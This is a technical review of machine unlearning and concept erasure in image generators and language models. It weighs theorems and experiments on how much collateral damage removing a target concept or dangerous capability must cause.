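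The proof starts with a prompt that always produced a horse before the edit. After the edit, it may do so with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The probability falls by at least $1-\varepsilon$, so by the definition of $L$ the activations must move by at least $\Delta = (1-\varepsilon)/L$. Wang and colleagues then assume that at least a share $\kappa$ of the prompts about other concepts have activations in the overlap, and that the edit also moves those activations by at least $\Delta$. The average movement across prompts about other concepts is therefore at least $\kappa\Delta$, even if the activations outside the overlap don't move.

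The last step is simple arithmetic, so the result depends on the assumptions behind the other two.

### Must every target activation move?

A filter that blanks any finished picture of a horse would stop the system from outputting pictures of horses without moving any activations. An edit that acts only after the step where the experimenters record activations could do the same. No finite $L$ fits such a case, because the probability falls from 1 to 0 with no movement. Wang and colleagues treat $L$ as covering changes elsewhere in the network, and they limit the theorem to methods that move the target's activations.

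They estimated $L$ by changing prompts in the original model, for example by replacing "horse" with "stallion" or moving the scene from a field to a beach. Across the pairs of prompts they tested, the probability changed by at most 0.174 per unit of distance. But the proof compares the original model with the edited one on the same prompt, which this test doesn't cover.

They also measured movement after each of six methods had erased horses. Activations for horse prompts moved by about 6 to 16 on average, which is consistent with the minimum of 5.5, but an average can't show that every activation moved that far. SEOT, which changes the encoding of the prompt and not the model's weights, had no measurable effect at another layer they examined, so they left it out of the measurements there. Yet SEOT removed castles from 98% of the images whose prompts named them, and the model kept 98% of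 its ability to draw neighbouring concepts.

### From overlap to a share of prompts

The assumption that connects overlap to prompts, called "mass-volume regularity", appears only in the full proof, in Appendix G. It requires that a randomly chosen prompt about another concept have at least a $\kappa$ chance of landing in the overlap. Wang and colleagues state that this holds when each concept's prompts are spread roughly evenly over its region.

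The proof requires a share of the other concepts' prompts to land in the overlap, but $\kappa$ measures the overlap as a share of the target's region. These shares can differ even when prompts are spread evenly over each region. Suppose the target is horses, the horse region has a volume of 10, and it shares a volume of 8 with the donkey region, so $\kappa$ is 0.8. Suppose also that donkeys are the only other concept. If the donkey region has a volume of 10, 80% of the donkey prompts land in the overlap, as the proof requires. If it has a volume of 40, only 20% do.

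Unrelated concepts further lower the share of other prompts that land in the overlap. If we return the donkey region to a volume of 10 and add nine concepts that are far from horses, that share is only 8%. The overlap coefficient is still 0.8, but the minimum average movement falls from about 4.4 to 0.44.

An experimenter could repair this part of the argument by measuring the share of donkey prompts that land in the horse region and using that number in place of $\kappa$. This would give a minimum for donkeys alone, which is closer to what a developer wants to know.

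### Must similar activations move together?

The edit must move a horse prompt's activation to lower the chance of producing a horse. That reason doesn't apply to a donkey prompt that never produces a horse. The proof still applies the minimum movement to the donkey prompt, because its activation lies in the target's widened region and the edit's effect varies continuously across activations. But continuity doesn't preserve the minimum, since the movement could shrink smoothly from 5.5 at a horse activation to zero at a donkey activation some distance away.

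The definition of $L$ forces such a distance. If one prompt always produces a horse and another never does, their activations must be at least $1/L$ apart, or about 5.7 with the estimate above, so the two prompts can't share an activation. The donkey prompt can lie in the horse region only because that region was widened, and the proof holds only if the edit treats these different activations alike.

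Also, a real edit changes the weights or the encoding of the prompt, not just one layer's activations. Two prompts with similar activations at the measured layer may differ earlier in the network, and that difference can let the edit affect one more than the other.

*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) shows how an edit can separate overlapping directions. Its method, CARE, works on the vectors that cross-attention computes from the words of a prompt. An older method, AdaVD, removes the part of each vector that lies along the target's direction. Suppose a retained concept has the vector $(1, 0)$ and the target has $(0.8, 0.6)$. AdaVD moves the retained vector to $(0.36, -0.48)$, a distance of 0.8 from where it started.

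In its strictest form, CARE removes only the part of the target that the retained concepts don't share, which here lies along $(0, 1)$. The retained vector doesn't move, and the target moves a distance of 0.6, to $(0.8, 0)$. If the target were almost identical to the retained concept, at $(0.995, 0.1)$, the same edit would move it by only 0.1, which might not be enough to erase it. Overlap therefore makes the target harder to erase without forcing the two concepts to move together.

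Upman and colleagues tested a softer version on Stable Diffusion v1.4. After they erased Snoopy, the images' score for matching the word "Snoopy" was 19.4, lower than the 20.3 after AdaVD and the original model's 28.5. Images of all five retained concepts also changed less than they did with AdaVD. For Mickey Mouse, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of images was 4.4 instead of 5.7. Some of AdaVD's damage was therefore avoidable. The advantage was less clear when they erased Snoopy and Mickey together, because CARE removed Mickey less completely than AdaVD did. They didn't measure $\kappa$, so their results can't test the theorem's formula.

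### Movement is not the same as lost ability

The constant $L$ gives an upper bound on how much the model's output can change when its activations move a given distance. It gives no lower bound, because later layers may compensate for the movement. Proving that the activations must move some minimum distance therefore doesn't prove that the model must lose some minimum amount of ability.

Wang and colleagues' own measurements show how far apart the two can be. The table compares two methods that retrain the generator. ESD trains it not to respond to the target's name, while STEREO first searches for artificial words that still make it produce the target, then trains against those too. Neighbour preservation is the accuracy of an image classifier on pictures of neighbouring concepts, as a percentage of its accuracy before the edit. The distances in the table are much larger than those above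 because they come from a different layer and aren't averaged over the image.

| Target and method | Target removed when named | Movement of neighbours' activations | Neighbour preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, ESD | 75.0% | 235 | 93.5% |
| Dog, STEREO | 100.0% | 257 | 1.8% |
| Castle, ESD | 88.0% | 128 | 83.0% |
| Castle, STEREO | 100.0% | 76 | 32.0% |

For dogs, the two methods moved the neighbours' activations almost equally far, but one preserved nearly all of the model's ability and the other almost none. For castles, STEREO moved the neighbours' activations less than the other method did but caused much more damage. The direction of the movement seems to matter more than its length, and the theorem covers only the length.

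### Thirteen methods on Stable Diffusion

The experiments may reveal a real pattern even if the proof does not establish one. Wang and colleagues applied 13 unlearning methods to Stable Diffusion v1.4, targeting dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles separately. They tested removal with prompts that named the target and with indirect prompts such as "a jockey at the racetrack", which can produce a horse without mentioning one.

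Averaged over the targets, no method both removed the target from more than 90% of the images whose prompts named it and kept neighbour preservation above 80%. TRUST, which retrains only the parts of the network most associated with the target, came closest, with 94.2% removal and 76.4% preservation. UCE, which edits the weights with a formula, had the highest preservation, at 88.6%, but removed the target from 80.6% of the images.

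The next table gives the results by target for STEREO and AdvUnlearn, the two methods that train against attempts to recover the target. "Indirect" is the percentage of indirect prompts that still produced the target.

| Target | Overlap | STEREO: removed | Indirect | Neighbours kept | AdvUnlearn: removed | Indirect | Neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 32.0 | 100.0 | 1.0 | 83.1 |
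| Cat | 0.77 | 93.0 | 7.0 | 27.6 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 72.4 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 100.0 | 7.5 | 14.7 | 97.5 | 23.0 | 71.4 |
| Bear | 0.82 | 99.5 | 2.0 | 13.8 | 99.0 | 1.0 | 67.4 |
| Dog | 0.89 | 100.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 96.0 | 20.0 | 63.1 |

Neighbour preservation falls as overlap rises for both methods, but most of STEREO's damage was avoidable on at least three targets. On cats, AdvUnlearn dominated STEREO, removing more of the target by both tests and preserving 45 points more of the neighbours. On bears and castles, AdvUnlearn preserved over 50 points more at nearly the same level of removal. The comparison is less clear for horses and dogs, where AdvUnlearn left many more ways to reach the target indirectly.

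A more serious problem is that some neighbours are examples of the concept being erased. The five neighbours of "dog" were puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever, all of which are dogs. The theorem's definition of robust erasure covers every prompt, so a model that met it for dogs could not draw a labrador either. STEREO's 1.8% may therefore be mostly successful removal, counted as damage because the classifier had separate labels for "dog" and "labrador". Four of the seven neighbours of "horse" (pony, mare, stallion and foal) are also horses, but donkey, zebra and mule are not.

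Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* by erasing one dog breed or one kind of flower and testing the others. Their method weakens the target's directions in the prompt's representation, strengthens those the target shares with its neighbours, and then clears any remaining traces from the affected part of the image. On Stable Diffusion v1.4, it removed alpine sea holly, a flower, from every test image and kept 82.1% accuracy on other flowers. It also removed the bluetick, a breed of hound, from every test image and kept 75.9% accuracy on other breeds.

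SLD, one of the 13 methods in the earlier experiment, did almost as well on the flower, removing it completely with 81.6% accuracy on the others. So a method can exceed both of Wang and colleagues' thresholds for some closely related concepts, though the scoring was different. Shi and colleagues did not measure overlap, so we can't tell whether this flower was an easy case.

### Using overlap as a forecast

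An experimenter can estimate overlap from the model before any unlearning. Wang and colleagues used the same 50 prompts for each concept, changing only the concept's name. They picked the neighbours whose average activations were closest to the target's, then calculated the share of the target's activations that lay close to at least one neighbour's activation. "Close" meant no further than the median distance between two of the target's own activations.

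For horses, mares alone gave an overlap of 0.78. Adding ponies raised it to 0.81, and adding five more neighbours didn't change it. Castles had six neighbours but an overlap of only 0.27, so the estimate isn't just a count of related concepts. The estimate doesn't depend on how much forgetting the developer requires at each step, unlike the result of Chen and colleagues' gradient test.

Wang and colleagues tested the forecast on five more targets (snakes, fish, trees, butterflies and cars), with overlaps from 0.37 to 0.83. Neighbour preservation, averaged over four methods, fell steadily from 65.0% for snakes to 58.8% for cars, which is a small drop for such a wide range of overlap. The methods also removed cars less completely than snakes, so the drop might have been larger if they had removed both to the same degree.

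STEREO gives a cleaner comparison because it removed at least 93% of every target. Across the ten targets, the rank correlation between overlap and STEREO's neighbour preservation is about −0.81, where −1 would mean a perfectly reversed order. For ESD it is only about −0.15, but the share of images from which ESD removed the target varied from 40% to 98%, which could hide a relationship. Overlap therefore seems more useful for predicting which removals will damage neighbours most when the method is aggressive than when it is milder.

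Among the individual targets reported for this model, only castles and snakes, which had the lowest overlaps, passed both thresholds. ESD passed both for snakes, with 97.9% removal and 81.3% neighbour preservation. But the neighbours of "snake" included cobras, pythons and rattlesnakes, so the edited model had mostly stopped responding to the word and could still draw the animals.

The estimate also depends on the layer and the image-generation step at which the experimenter measures it. Across six layers, the overlap for castles ranged from 0.00 to 0.39, and at one layer it was higher than the overlap for cats. At the usual layer, it was 0.77 at step 10, 0.27 at step 25 and 0.20 at step 40. The order of the targets was much more stable than the values, with rank correlations of at least 0.80 between the usual layer and each of the others. A developer can therefore use the estimate to rank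 targets, but can't put one value into the formula and treat the result as the minimum damage.

This sensitivity weakens Wang and colleagues' most precise evidence for the formula. For each of the five original targets, they calculated the value of $L$ that would put STEREO's measured movements exactly on the bound, and every value fell between 0.0032 and 0.0035. But they measured the movement and the overlap at different layers. If we use the overlap from the layer where they measured the movement, $L$ varies much more widely, from about 0.0015 for cats to 0.0050 for castles.

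### Results on two newer generators

Wang and colleagues also tried ESD on SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion. Neighbour preservation was 90.9% for cats (overlap 0.65), 85.0% for castles (0.72) and 77.1% for dogs (0.92). Preservation fell as overlap rose, as forecast, although three targets are too few to support a firm conclusion. ESD also removed cats from 99% of the images whose prompts named them and castles from 91%, so both targets passed the thresholds despite their high overlap.

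ESD did better on both measures on SDXL than on Stable Diffusion v1.4, where it removed cats from only 66% of images and preserved 87.4% of the neighbours. The experimenters changed different weights and used a higher learning rate on SDXL, which may explain part of the improvement. Still, a level of overlap that seemed to rule out a good result on v1.4 did not rule one out on SDXL.

FLUX, the other generator, processes text and image together and has no layer that corresponds to the one used for the estimate. A substitute measure gave overlaps close to 1 for every target, and also for airplanes and teapots, so it couldn't distinguish related concepts from unrelated ones. ESD left neighbour preservation at 36% to 41% for dogs, cats and castles, while preservation of unrelated concepts stayed above 95%. The damage was concentrated near the target, but it is unknown whether overlap explains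 this.

### A bound from the angles between updates

A related result uses the directions in which training changed the weights. *EASE* (Ding, Wu and Huang, 2026) studies federated learning for models that match pictures to captions. When one participant withdraws, the server pairs the main directions of that participant's past updates with those of everyone else's and computes the cosine of the angle between each pair. A cosine near 1 means that the withdrawn participant and the others share the direction, and a cosine near 0 means that only the withdrawn participant uses it.

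Their method removes only the forgotten directions whose cosine with the retained directions is at most a chosen threshold, $\delta$. They prove that this removes at most a fraction $\delta^2$ of the squared length of any update within the retained directions. For example, if the retained direction is $(1, 0)$ and the forgotten one is $(0.6, 0.8)$, their cosine is 0.6, so removing the forgotten direction removes 0.36 of the squared length of a retained update. With a cosine of 0.1, the loss would be 0.01.

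This is an upper limit on the harm from one procedure, like the cap in *CurvDelta*, not a minimum. Raising the threshold removes more of the target's directions but also raises the limit. The limit applies to distances inside the model, as the overlap theorem does, not to ability.

In a test on captioned photographs, the edited model correctly matched 0.3% of the withdrawn pairs and 86.5% of the retained ones. A model retrained without the withdrawn data scored 0.1% and 90.7%. When Ding and colleagues left out the step that separates shared directions from exclusive ones, the edited model scored 18.4% and 24.6%. Most of the damage in that simpler version was therefore avoidable, even though the participants' updates overlapped considerably.

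### One model's representation

The overlap theorem starts from the activations of one trained model, which depend on more than the subject. The estimated overlap for castles was 0.27 in Stable Diffusion v1.4 and 0.72 in SDXL, and the language-model experiment on biology also produced different degrees of overlap from the same text. Even if every assumption held, the theorem would support a claim only about edits to a particular model, and a developer could still train another one with less overlap.

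The theorem's measure of damage is also unsuited to comparing separately trained models. A generator trained without pictures of horses could draw donkeys just as well as the original but represent them with completely different activations, which the theorem would count as a disturbance. Dolgova and Stich avoid this by defining collateral forgetting as worse predictions than a retrained model would make. A minimum that holds for any model has to come from the knowledge that the two capabilities require, regardless of how a model represents it.

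Wang and colleagues tested only animals, plants and everyday objects. They acknowledge that they did not test harmful content, and they suggest, without testing it, that language models might face a similar trade-off. To apply their method to dangerous biology, a developer would first have to decide which virology questions are part of the target and which are its neighbours. If some questions counted as neighbours are actually part of the target, as labradors are dogs, removing the target will always appear to cause damage, however the model represents them.

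## When both capabilities need the same knowledge

If a useful capability and a dangerous one depend on the same knowledge, removing the dangerous one will do some damage to the useful one, however the developer trains the model. The simplest case is a set of harmless facts that together imply the fact to be removed. A model that has forgotten that Camila Flores has a child called Wyatt Ross can still work it out if it knows that her husband is Xavier Ross and that Xavier is Wyatt's father.

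### Facts that imply the target

In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) use this example to define deep unlearning. They start with the facts a model knows and a list of rules, such as the rule that a husband's child is also the wife's. They apply the rules until no new facts appear. The model has deeply unlearned the target only if the target is not among the results.

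To meet this standard, the model has to lose at least one fact from every route to the target. In the example, it can keep the fact about the marriage or the fact about Wyatt's father, but not both. If it also stores the fact that Wyatt's mother is Camila, it has to lose that too, because that fact alone implies the target. The model therefore has to lose two facts besides the target, whatever the training method. Making it worse at reasoning wouldn't help, since a user could ask for the facts one at a time and combine them.

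The developer can still choose which facts to give up. Wu and colleagues call a set of removed facts minimal if restoring any of them would make the target deducible again. For more than half of the facts in their dataset, their search found between 6 and 17 minimal sets. The developer must lose at least the value of the least valuable minimal set.

Their dataset contains 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, with 48 rules for deducing the relationships. They fine-tuned four language models on it and tried to remove 55 relationships, one at a time, with four unlearning methods. They scored each result on recall and accuracy. Recall is the share of facts in a minimal set that the model lost, calculated for the minimal set that best matches what it lost. Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that the model kept. A perfect method would score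 1 on both, but none averaged at least 0.8 on both.

Gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B came closest. At a recall of at least 0.8, its average accuracy was 0.77, so the model lost about 160 facts it could have kept. It kept about 60% of the other family relationships and more than 80% of the biographical facts. Deeply unlearning one relationship can require losing more than ten facts, so logical necessity explains only a small part of the damage. These results may still be too favourable, because losing only 80% of a minimal set leaves the target deducible unless other losses happen to block the remaining ways to deduce it.

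*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) searches for the least damaging set of supporting facts to remove. It treats facts as links between people, places and things, and looks for the minimum cut, which is the set of links that breaks every route to the target with the least total damage. For example, a model could deduce that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings because they share a father or because they share a mother. Suppose removing the facts about Ron's father and mother would do 0.9 and 0.8 units of damage, and removing those about Ginny's would do 0.6 and 0.7. The minimum cut removes both facts about Ginny, for a total damage of 1.3, and keeps both facts about Ron.

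Wang and colleagues used the model's confidence in each fact as the penalty for losing it, which protects the facts with the highest confidence but not necessarily the most useful ones. They then removed 100 facts about the Harry Potter books from two models. The table shows their results for NPO with a retain loss. The first score in each cell measures how thoroughly the unlearning broke the routes to the targets, from 0 to 1, and the second is the percentage of nearby facts for which the model's answer stayed the same.

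| Facts chosen for removal | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.56, 94.8% | 0.39, 92.6% |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.95, 61.3% | 1.00, 19.6% |
| Targets and the minimum cut | 0.88, 89.1% | 0.58, 84.4% |

On Qwen, the minimum cut broke nearly as many routes as removing every supporting fact, and did much less damage. The nearby facts in this test exclude the supporting facts, so none of the damage in the table was logically necessary. On Gemma, the cut left many routes open. The search found 1,376 valid routes for that model, compared with 2,794 in a reference graph built from the books. Finding more routes can't lower the minimum cost, because the cut would have to break those routes too.

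Routes can also involve reasoning other than a chain of links. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six forms of reasoning, including elimination and reasoning backwards from a false consequence. After one unlearning method, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell by 64% on questions that used the removed fact in a chain, but by only 28% on those that required reasoning backwards. A developer who looks only for chains may therefore underestimate how much knowledge must be removed.

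### Facts that make the target likely

Many facts support a target without proving it. Wyatt could be Xavier's child from an earlier marriage, so even the rule in the first example is only usually right. The invented families also contain clues that none of the 48 rules uses. For example, children take their father's surname and are usually born in the same state as a parent.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of evidence with real facts. A model that has lost the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano may still retain the facts that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. The researchers removed 200 facts from each of two models, then used another language model to rate how confidently each removed fact could be inferred from the related facts that the model retained. In most cases, counting these related facts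 lowered the measured forgetting by at least 20%.

They also report that when a model kept its knowledge of nearby facts, most of the support for the target usually survived too, but one of their runs is an exception. When they applied NPO to a small set of added weights in Llama 3 8B, the model kept only 6% of the supporting facts, yet gave the same answers as before on 93.6% of the nearby facts that didn't support the targets. So an algorithm can sometimes remove the supporting facts while leaving most other nearby facts intact.

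A test of neighbouring knowledge should also distinguish facts that support the target from facts that are independent of it. If it counts the loss of a supporting fact as damage, no method can both remove the target completely and get a perfect score. *GONE* (2026), a benchmark built from networks of facts, requires models to preserve only the nearby facts that are independent of the target in meaning.

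### A limit from correlation

When one quantity is evidence about another, we can calculate how much worse a model must become at predicting the second if we remove all its information about the first. Suppose a medical model reads patients' records. Let $z$ be a patient's height and $y$ their weight, both rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and jointly normal with correlation $r$. The developer wants the model's representation of each patient, $T$, to predict weight as well as possible but contain no information about height.

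We can split weight into a part that height predicts and a part that it doesn't:

$$y = r z + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,e.$$

Here $e$ is independent of $z$ and also has mean 0 and variance 1. The best prediction of $y$ from $T$ is its average value given $T$:

$$E[y\mid T] = r\,E[z\mid T] + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,E[e\mid T].$$

Since $T$ is independent of height, $E[z\mid T]$ is always 0 and the first term disappears. The average of $e$ given $T$ can't vary more than $e$ itself, so the variance of the second term is at most $1-r^2$. The representation can therefore explain at most a share $1-r^2$ of the variance in weight, which is 36% when $r = 0.8$ and 91% when $r = 0.3$. A representation that contains only $e$ reaches this limit.

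For example, if $r = 0.8$, a patient with $z = 1$ and $e = 0.5$ has a weight of $0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1$. A model that can use only $e$ would predict 0.3.

The proof assumes nothing about the network or its training, so the limit holds for any model. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao, Dan and colleagues, 2020) proves it without assuming normal distributions, although the limit may then be unreachable. The paper also proves the reverse, that a representation that keeps everything about $y$ must explain at least $r^2$ of the variance in $z$. For example, if weight and height have a correlation of 0.8, a representation that keeps a patient's exact weight can explain 64% of the variation in height.

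Zhao and colleagues also calculate what happens if the developer allows a small trace of $z$ to remain. If the representation may explain a share $\alpha$ of the variance in $z$, with $\alpha$ no greater than $r^2$, the most it can explain of $y$ is

$$\left(r\sqrt{\alpha} + \sqrt{(1-r^2)(1-\alpha)}\right)^2.$$

| Share of $z$ allowed to remain | Most of $y$ kept, $r = 0.8$ | Most of $y$ kept, $r = 0.3$ |
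|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36% | 91% |
| 1% | 46% | 96% |
| 5% | 58% | 99% |
| 10% | 68% | 100% |
| 25% | 85% | 100% |
| 64% | 100% | 100% |

Removing the last traces of $z$ does the most damage to the capability being kept. If height and weight have a correlation of 0.8, leaving the model able to explain a tenth of the variance in height, rather than none, nearly doubles how much of the variance in weight it can explain.

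### Concept erasure and fair representations

Researchers in concept erasure try to remove one attribute, such as gender, from a model's representations and keep the rest. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for the smallest change that leaves a representation uncorrelated with the attribute. When the attribute's value is known for each data point, the method subtracts what a linear regression on the attribute predicts. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, it replaces $y$ with $y - 0.8z = 0.6e$, which reaches the 36% limit.

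Uncorrelated variables are independent if they are jointly normal, but not in general. Suppose a representation is equally likely to be −1 or 1 for one group and −2 or 2 for another. Its average is zero in both groups, so it has no correlation with group membership and the formula leaves it unchanged. But you can still tell the groups apart, because its absolute value is 1 in the first group and 2 in the second.

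*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a related method, SPLINCE, which also preserves the covariance between the representation and a useful task. This does not avoid the limit, because covariance can be preserved by rescaling the representation. In the example, a representation equal to $e/0.6$ has a covariance of 1 with $y$, the same as $y$ has with itself. It still explains only 36% of the variance in $y$, because multiplying $e$ by a constant adds no information.

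*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) measures what survives by information instead of variance. It proves that a representation with no information about a concept $A$ can keep at most $H(X\mid A)$ of the information in the original, $X$, where $H(X\mid A)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains once $A$ is known. For example, if $X$ is equally likely to be actor, actress, waiter or waitress, identifying it takes two bits, one for the job and one for the gender. Perfectly erasing gender leaves one bit, which can record the job. Erasure removes only the concept in this case because job and gender are independent. If one gender were more likely to wait tables, perfect erasure would also have to remove some information about the job.

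Work on fair decision-making gives a similar limit for yes-or-no questions. Suppose a hiring model predicts whether applicants are qualified, using a representation that must be independent of which of two equally large groups they belong to. Zhao and colleagues prove that the model's average loss is at least the difference between the groups' qualification rates times the entropy of group membership, which is about 0.69 here. If 70% of one group and 30% of the other are qualified, the loss is at least $0.4 \times 0.69$, or about 0.28, even if the original data allowed perfect predictions.

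### Why the limit may not apply to unlearning

These theorems require every trace of the target to disappear, but a developer may only need the model to fail at certain tasks. Suppose a dangerous task succeeds only if someone can estimate $z$ to within 0.1. Always guessing the average would succeed about 8% of the time. With a correlation of 0.8, a model that keeps all of $y$ can estimate $z$ as $0.8y$ and succeed about 13% of the time. If 13% is low enough, the developer doesn't have to damage $y$, whereas perfect erasure would remove 64% of its variance.

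A correlation in data also doesn't show that one skill requires the other. People who know anatomy are more likely to know how to stitch wounds, largely because medical schools teach both, but someone could learn anatomy from a book and never learn to stitch. Similarly, harmless and dangerous biology may appear together in a model's training text because the same researchers write about both. A developer could change that correlation by choosing different text.

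The limit is also hard to apply to what a model knows. Height and weight vary from patient to patient, but the way a particular virus enters a cell is the same in every question about it, so it isn't correlated with anything. To use the theorem, we would have to treat such facts as uncertain for someone who hasn't learned them and estimate how much learning one would reveal about another, which is much harder than estimating a correlation in a dataset.

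### Sorting dual-use knowledge

To find the cost that no model can avoid, a developer has to ask what each task requires. For virology, the answer might look like this in outline:

| Knowledge | Example | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the harmful task needs it | How to turn a virus into a weapon | Blocks the harmful task without affecting the useful one |
| Only the useful task needs it | How to treat an infected patient | Damages the useful task without improving safety |
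| Both tasks need it | How viruses enter cells and multiply | Blocks the harmful task and damages the useful one |

Shared knowledge can make it impossible to remove the harmful capability without damaging the useful one, but it doesn't always. If the harmful task also requires knowledge that the useful task doesn't, the developer can remove only that knowledge. This fails if the model can deduce what was removed from what it still knows, or if the user can supply it.

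Suppose the harmful task needs one fact of its own and two shared facts. One shared fact supports 3 useful answers and the other supports 40. Removing the fact that only the harmful task needs loses no useful answers. But if the model can deduce that fact from the two shared ones, one of those must be removed too, which loses at least 3 useful answers. If a method also loses the other 40, that further damage was avoidable.

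In an example from *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024), a tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. A developer can remove the concept of a tiger without harming anything else. But if a user describes a tiger in the prompt, the model can reason about tigers again because it still has every concept in the description. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove a concept such as stripes, which would also damage the model's knowledge of zebras.

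Shumailov and colleagues point out that the same problem would arise in a model that had never encountered tigers. They make a similar argument about a model that can answer school chemistry questions but isn't supposed to help make bombs, and conclude that developers also need to filter requests and answers. How much damage is unavoidable therefore depends on what the developer requires. Making a model ignorant of a subject may not damage its other capabilities, but making it unable to use an explanation of the subject can require removing knowledge that many other tasks need.

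Applying this sorting to dangerous biology would show how much of the damage to virology was necessary. Experts could go through the virology questions that Zephyr could no longer answer after RMU and mark those whose answers are needed for the dangerous tasks or would help someone deduce dangerous facts. The loss of any other answers would be avoidable for at least some other model, even if no edit of Zephyr could prevent it.

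## Comparing with models that were never taught the capability

In data filtering, a developer removes text about the target from the training data and trains a new model from scratch on the rest. If this model performs as poorly on the target as the unlearned model but better on a neighbouring subject such as virology, then a different model could have avoided some of the damage from unlearning.

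Suppose an ordinary model answers 52% of virology questions correctly, an unlearned version 23%, and a model trained on filtered data 45%, and the last two perform equally poorly on the target capability. Unlearning lowered the score by 29 points, and training a different model could have avoided at least 22 of them. The unavoidable loss is therefore at most 7 points. It may be smaller, because the filter probably removed some harmless virology too, and a more precise one might produce a model that scores 50%.

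More generally, let $D_u$ and $D_f$ be the damage to the neighbour in the unlearned and filtered models, and let $D^*$ be the least damage that any equally ignorant model could have. Then

$$D^* \le \min(D_u, D_f).$$

A filtered model that does worse than the unlearned one therefore tells us nothing new about the limit.

The comparison is fair only if both models lack the target knowledge to the same degree. Filtering the training data doesn't guarantee this, because some target text gets past the filter and a model may infer some of the missing facts from harmless ones.

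### Measuring lost knowledge in compute

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of training a 254-million-weight model on Wikipedia so that it would end up knowing little biology. A weak filter removed only the articles labelled as biology. A strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The third method was selective gradient masking, which Wybitul and colleagues later used to vary entanglement. After training, Shilov and colleagues also deleted the weights reserved for biology.

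Differences in loss are hard to interpret, so Shilov and colleagues converted them into a compute penalty. They trained ordinary models of four sizes and, for each group of subjects, fitted a curve

$$\ell = \alpha C^{-\beta},$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $C$ is the amount of computation used in training. If the ordinary model has loss $\ell_0$ and the altered model has loss $\ell$, the altered model's penalty is

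$$1 - \left(\frac{\ell_0}{\ell}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

A penalty of 95% means that an ordinary model could have reached the same loss with 5% of the compute. The penalty climbs quickly as the loss rises. If $\beta$ were 0.1, a loss 1% above the ordinary model's would give a penalty of about 9%, and a loss 10% above it would give 61%. A 95% penalty would require a loss 35% above the ordinary model's, and a 99% penalty would require a loss 58% above it.

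The table gives the penalties for the finished models. A negative penalty means that the model did better than the ordinary one.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Masking, then deletion | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The strict filter removed hardly any more biology than the weak one, but did far more damage to the adjacent subjects. That damage came mostly from removing the articles on those subjects, so it is weak evidence about whether medicine depends on biology. Masking removed more biology than the strict filter and damaged the adjacent subjects less, which shows that much of the strict filter's damage was avoidable. Masking did worse on general knowledge because it made training less efficient.

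The weak filter gives the most useful limit. For a model of this size that knows as little biology as the weakly filtered one, the unavoidable damage to medicine, chemistry and the environment is at most a 7% compute penalty. Shilov and colleagues argue that some damage is inherent, since learning biology helps a model with related subjects, and they expect a perfect filter to do more harm. But part of the 7% may be successful removal counted as damage, because an article on medicine contains sentences about cells and genes, which a model that knows no biology will predict badly.

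For the greater degree of removal that masking achieved, the limit is looser, at 38%. At any given loss on adjacent subjects, the masked model had a higher biology loss than either filtered model. But the weak-filtered model matches the masked model's loss on adjacent subjects only partway through training, when it is still worse at everything than it would be at the end. A developer who could accept the weak filter's level of removal would do better to finish that run.

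Masking also seems to work largely by preventing learning. Even before the deletion, the masked model had an 85% penalty on biology. A looser version, which let biology articles update more of the shared weights, had only a 30% penalty before deletion and an 88% penalty after. This is closer to removing a capability the model has learned.

### Imprecise labels can look like conflict

Wikipedia's labels apply to whole articles, so filtering by them creates a trade-off that doesn't depend on how a model stores knowledge. Suppose a hundred articles each contain 900 words of ordinary biology and 100 words of medicine, and the developer wants to remove the medicine. A filter that can only keep or delete whole articles has to delete 80% of the biology to remove 80% of the medicine. In a plot of the results, the two subjects would appear to conflict at every point, even though a filter that deleted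 individual words could remove all the medicine and keep all the biology.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this with medicine as the target and biology as the neighbour. They trained a small classifier to judge each token in its context, since a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. They tried two ways of filtering the tokens it marked. Neither trained the model to predict those tokens, but one left them in the text while the other replaced them with a placeholder. For comparison, they trained a second classifier to judge whole documents.

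They varied how much text each classifier removed, from 3% to 50% of all tokens, and trained a model with 521 million weights at each setting. For the same loss on medical text, filtering tokens gave a lower loss on biology papers than filtering documents. Some of the apparent conflict between medicine and biology therefore came from removing whole documents instead of individual tokens.

They also trained models of several sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, and token filtering removed more of the target than document filtering at every size. For the largest models, replacing medical tokens gave a 7,000-fold compute slowdown on medical text, meaning an ordinary model could reach the same loss with 1/7,000 of the compute. Document filtering gave about a 30-fold slowdown. In Shilov and colleagues' terms, these are penalties of about 99.99% and 97%.

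The most extreme figures are less certain than they look because they are extrapolations. In compute-optimal training, compute grows roughly with the square of model size, so the largest of Rathi and Radford's models would have used about 900 times as much compute as the smallest. A 7,000-fold slowdown would therefore fall well outside the range of ordinary models they trained. The 99% penalty for masking is also extrapolated, but less far. Both results still show very strong removal.

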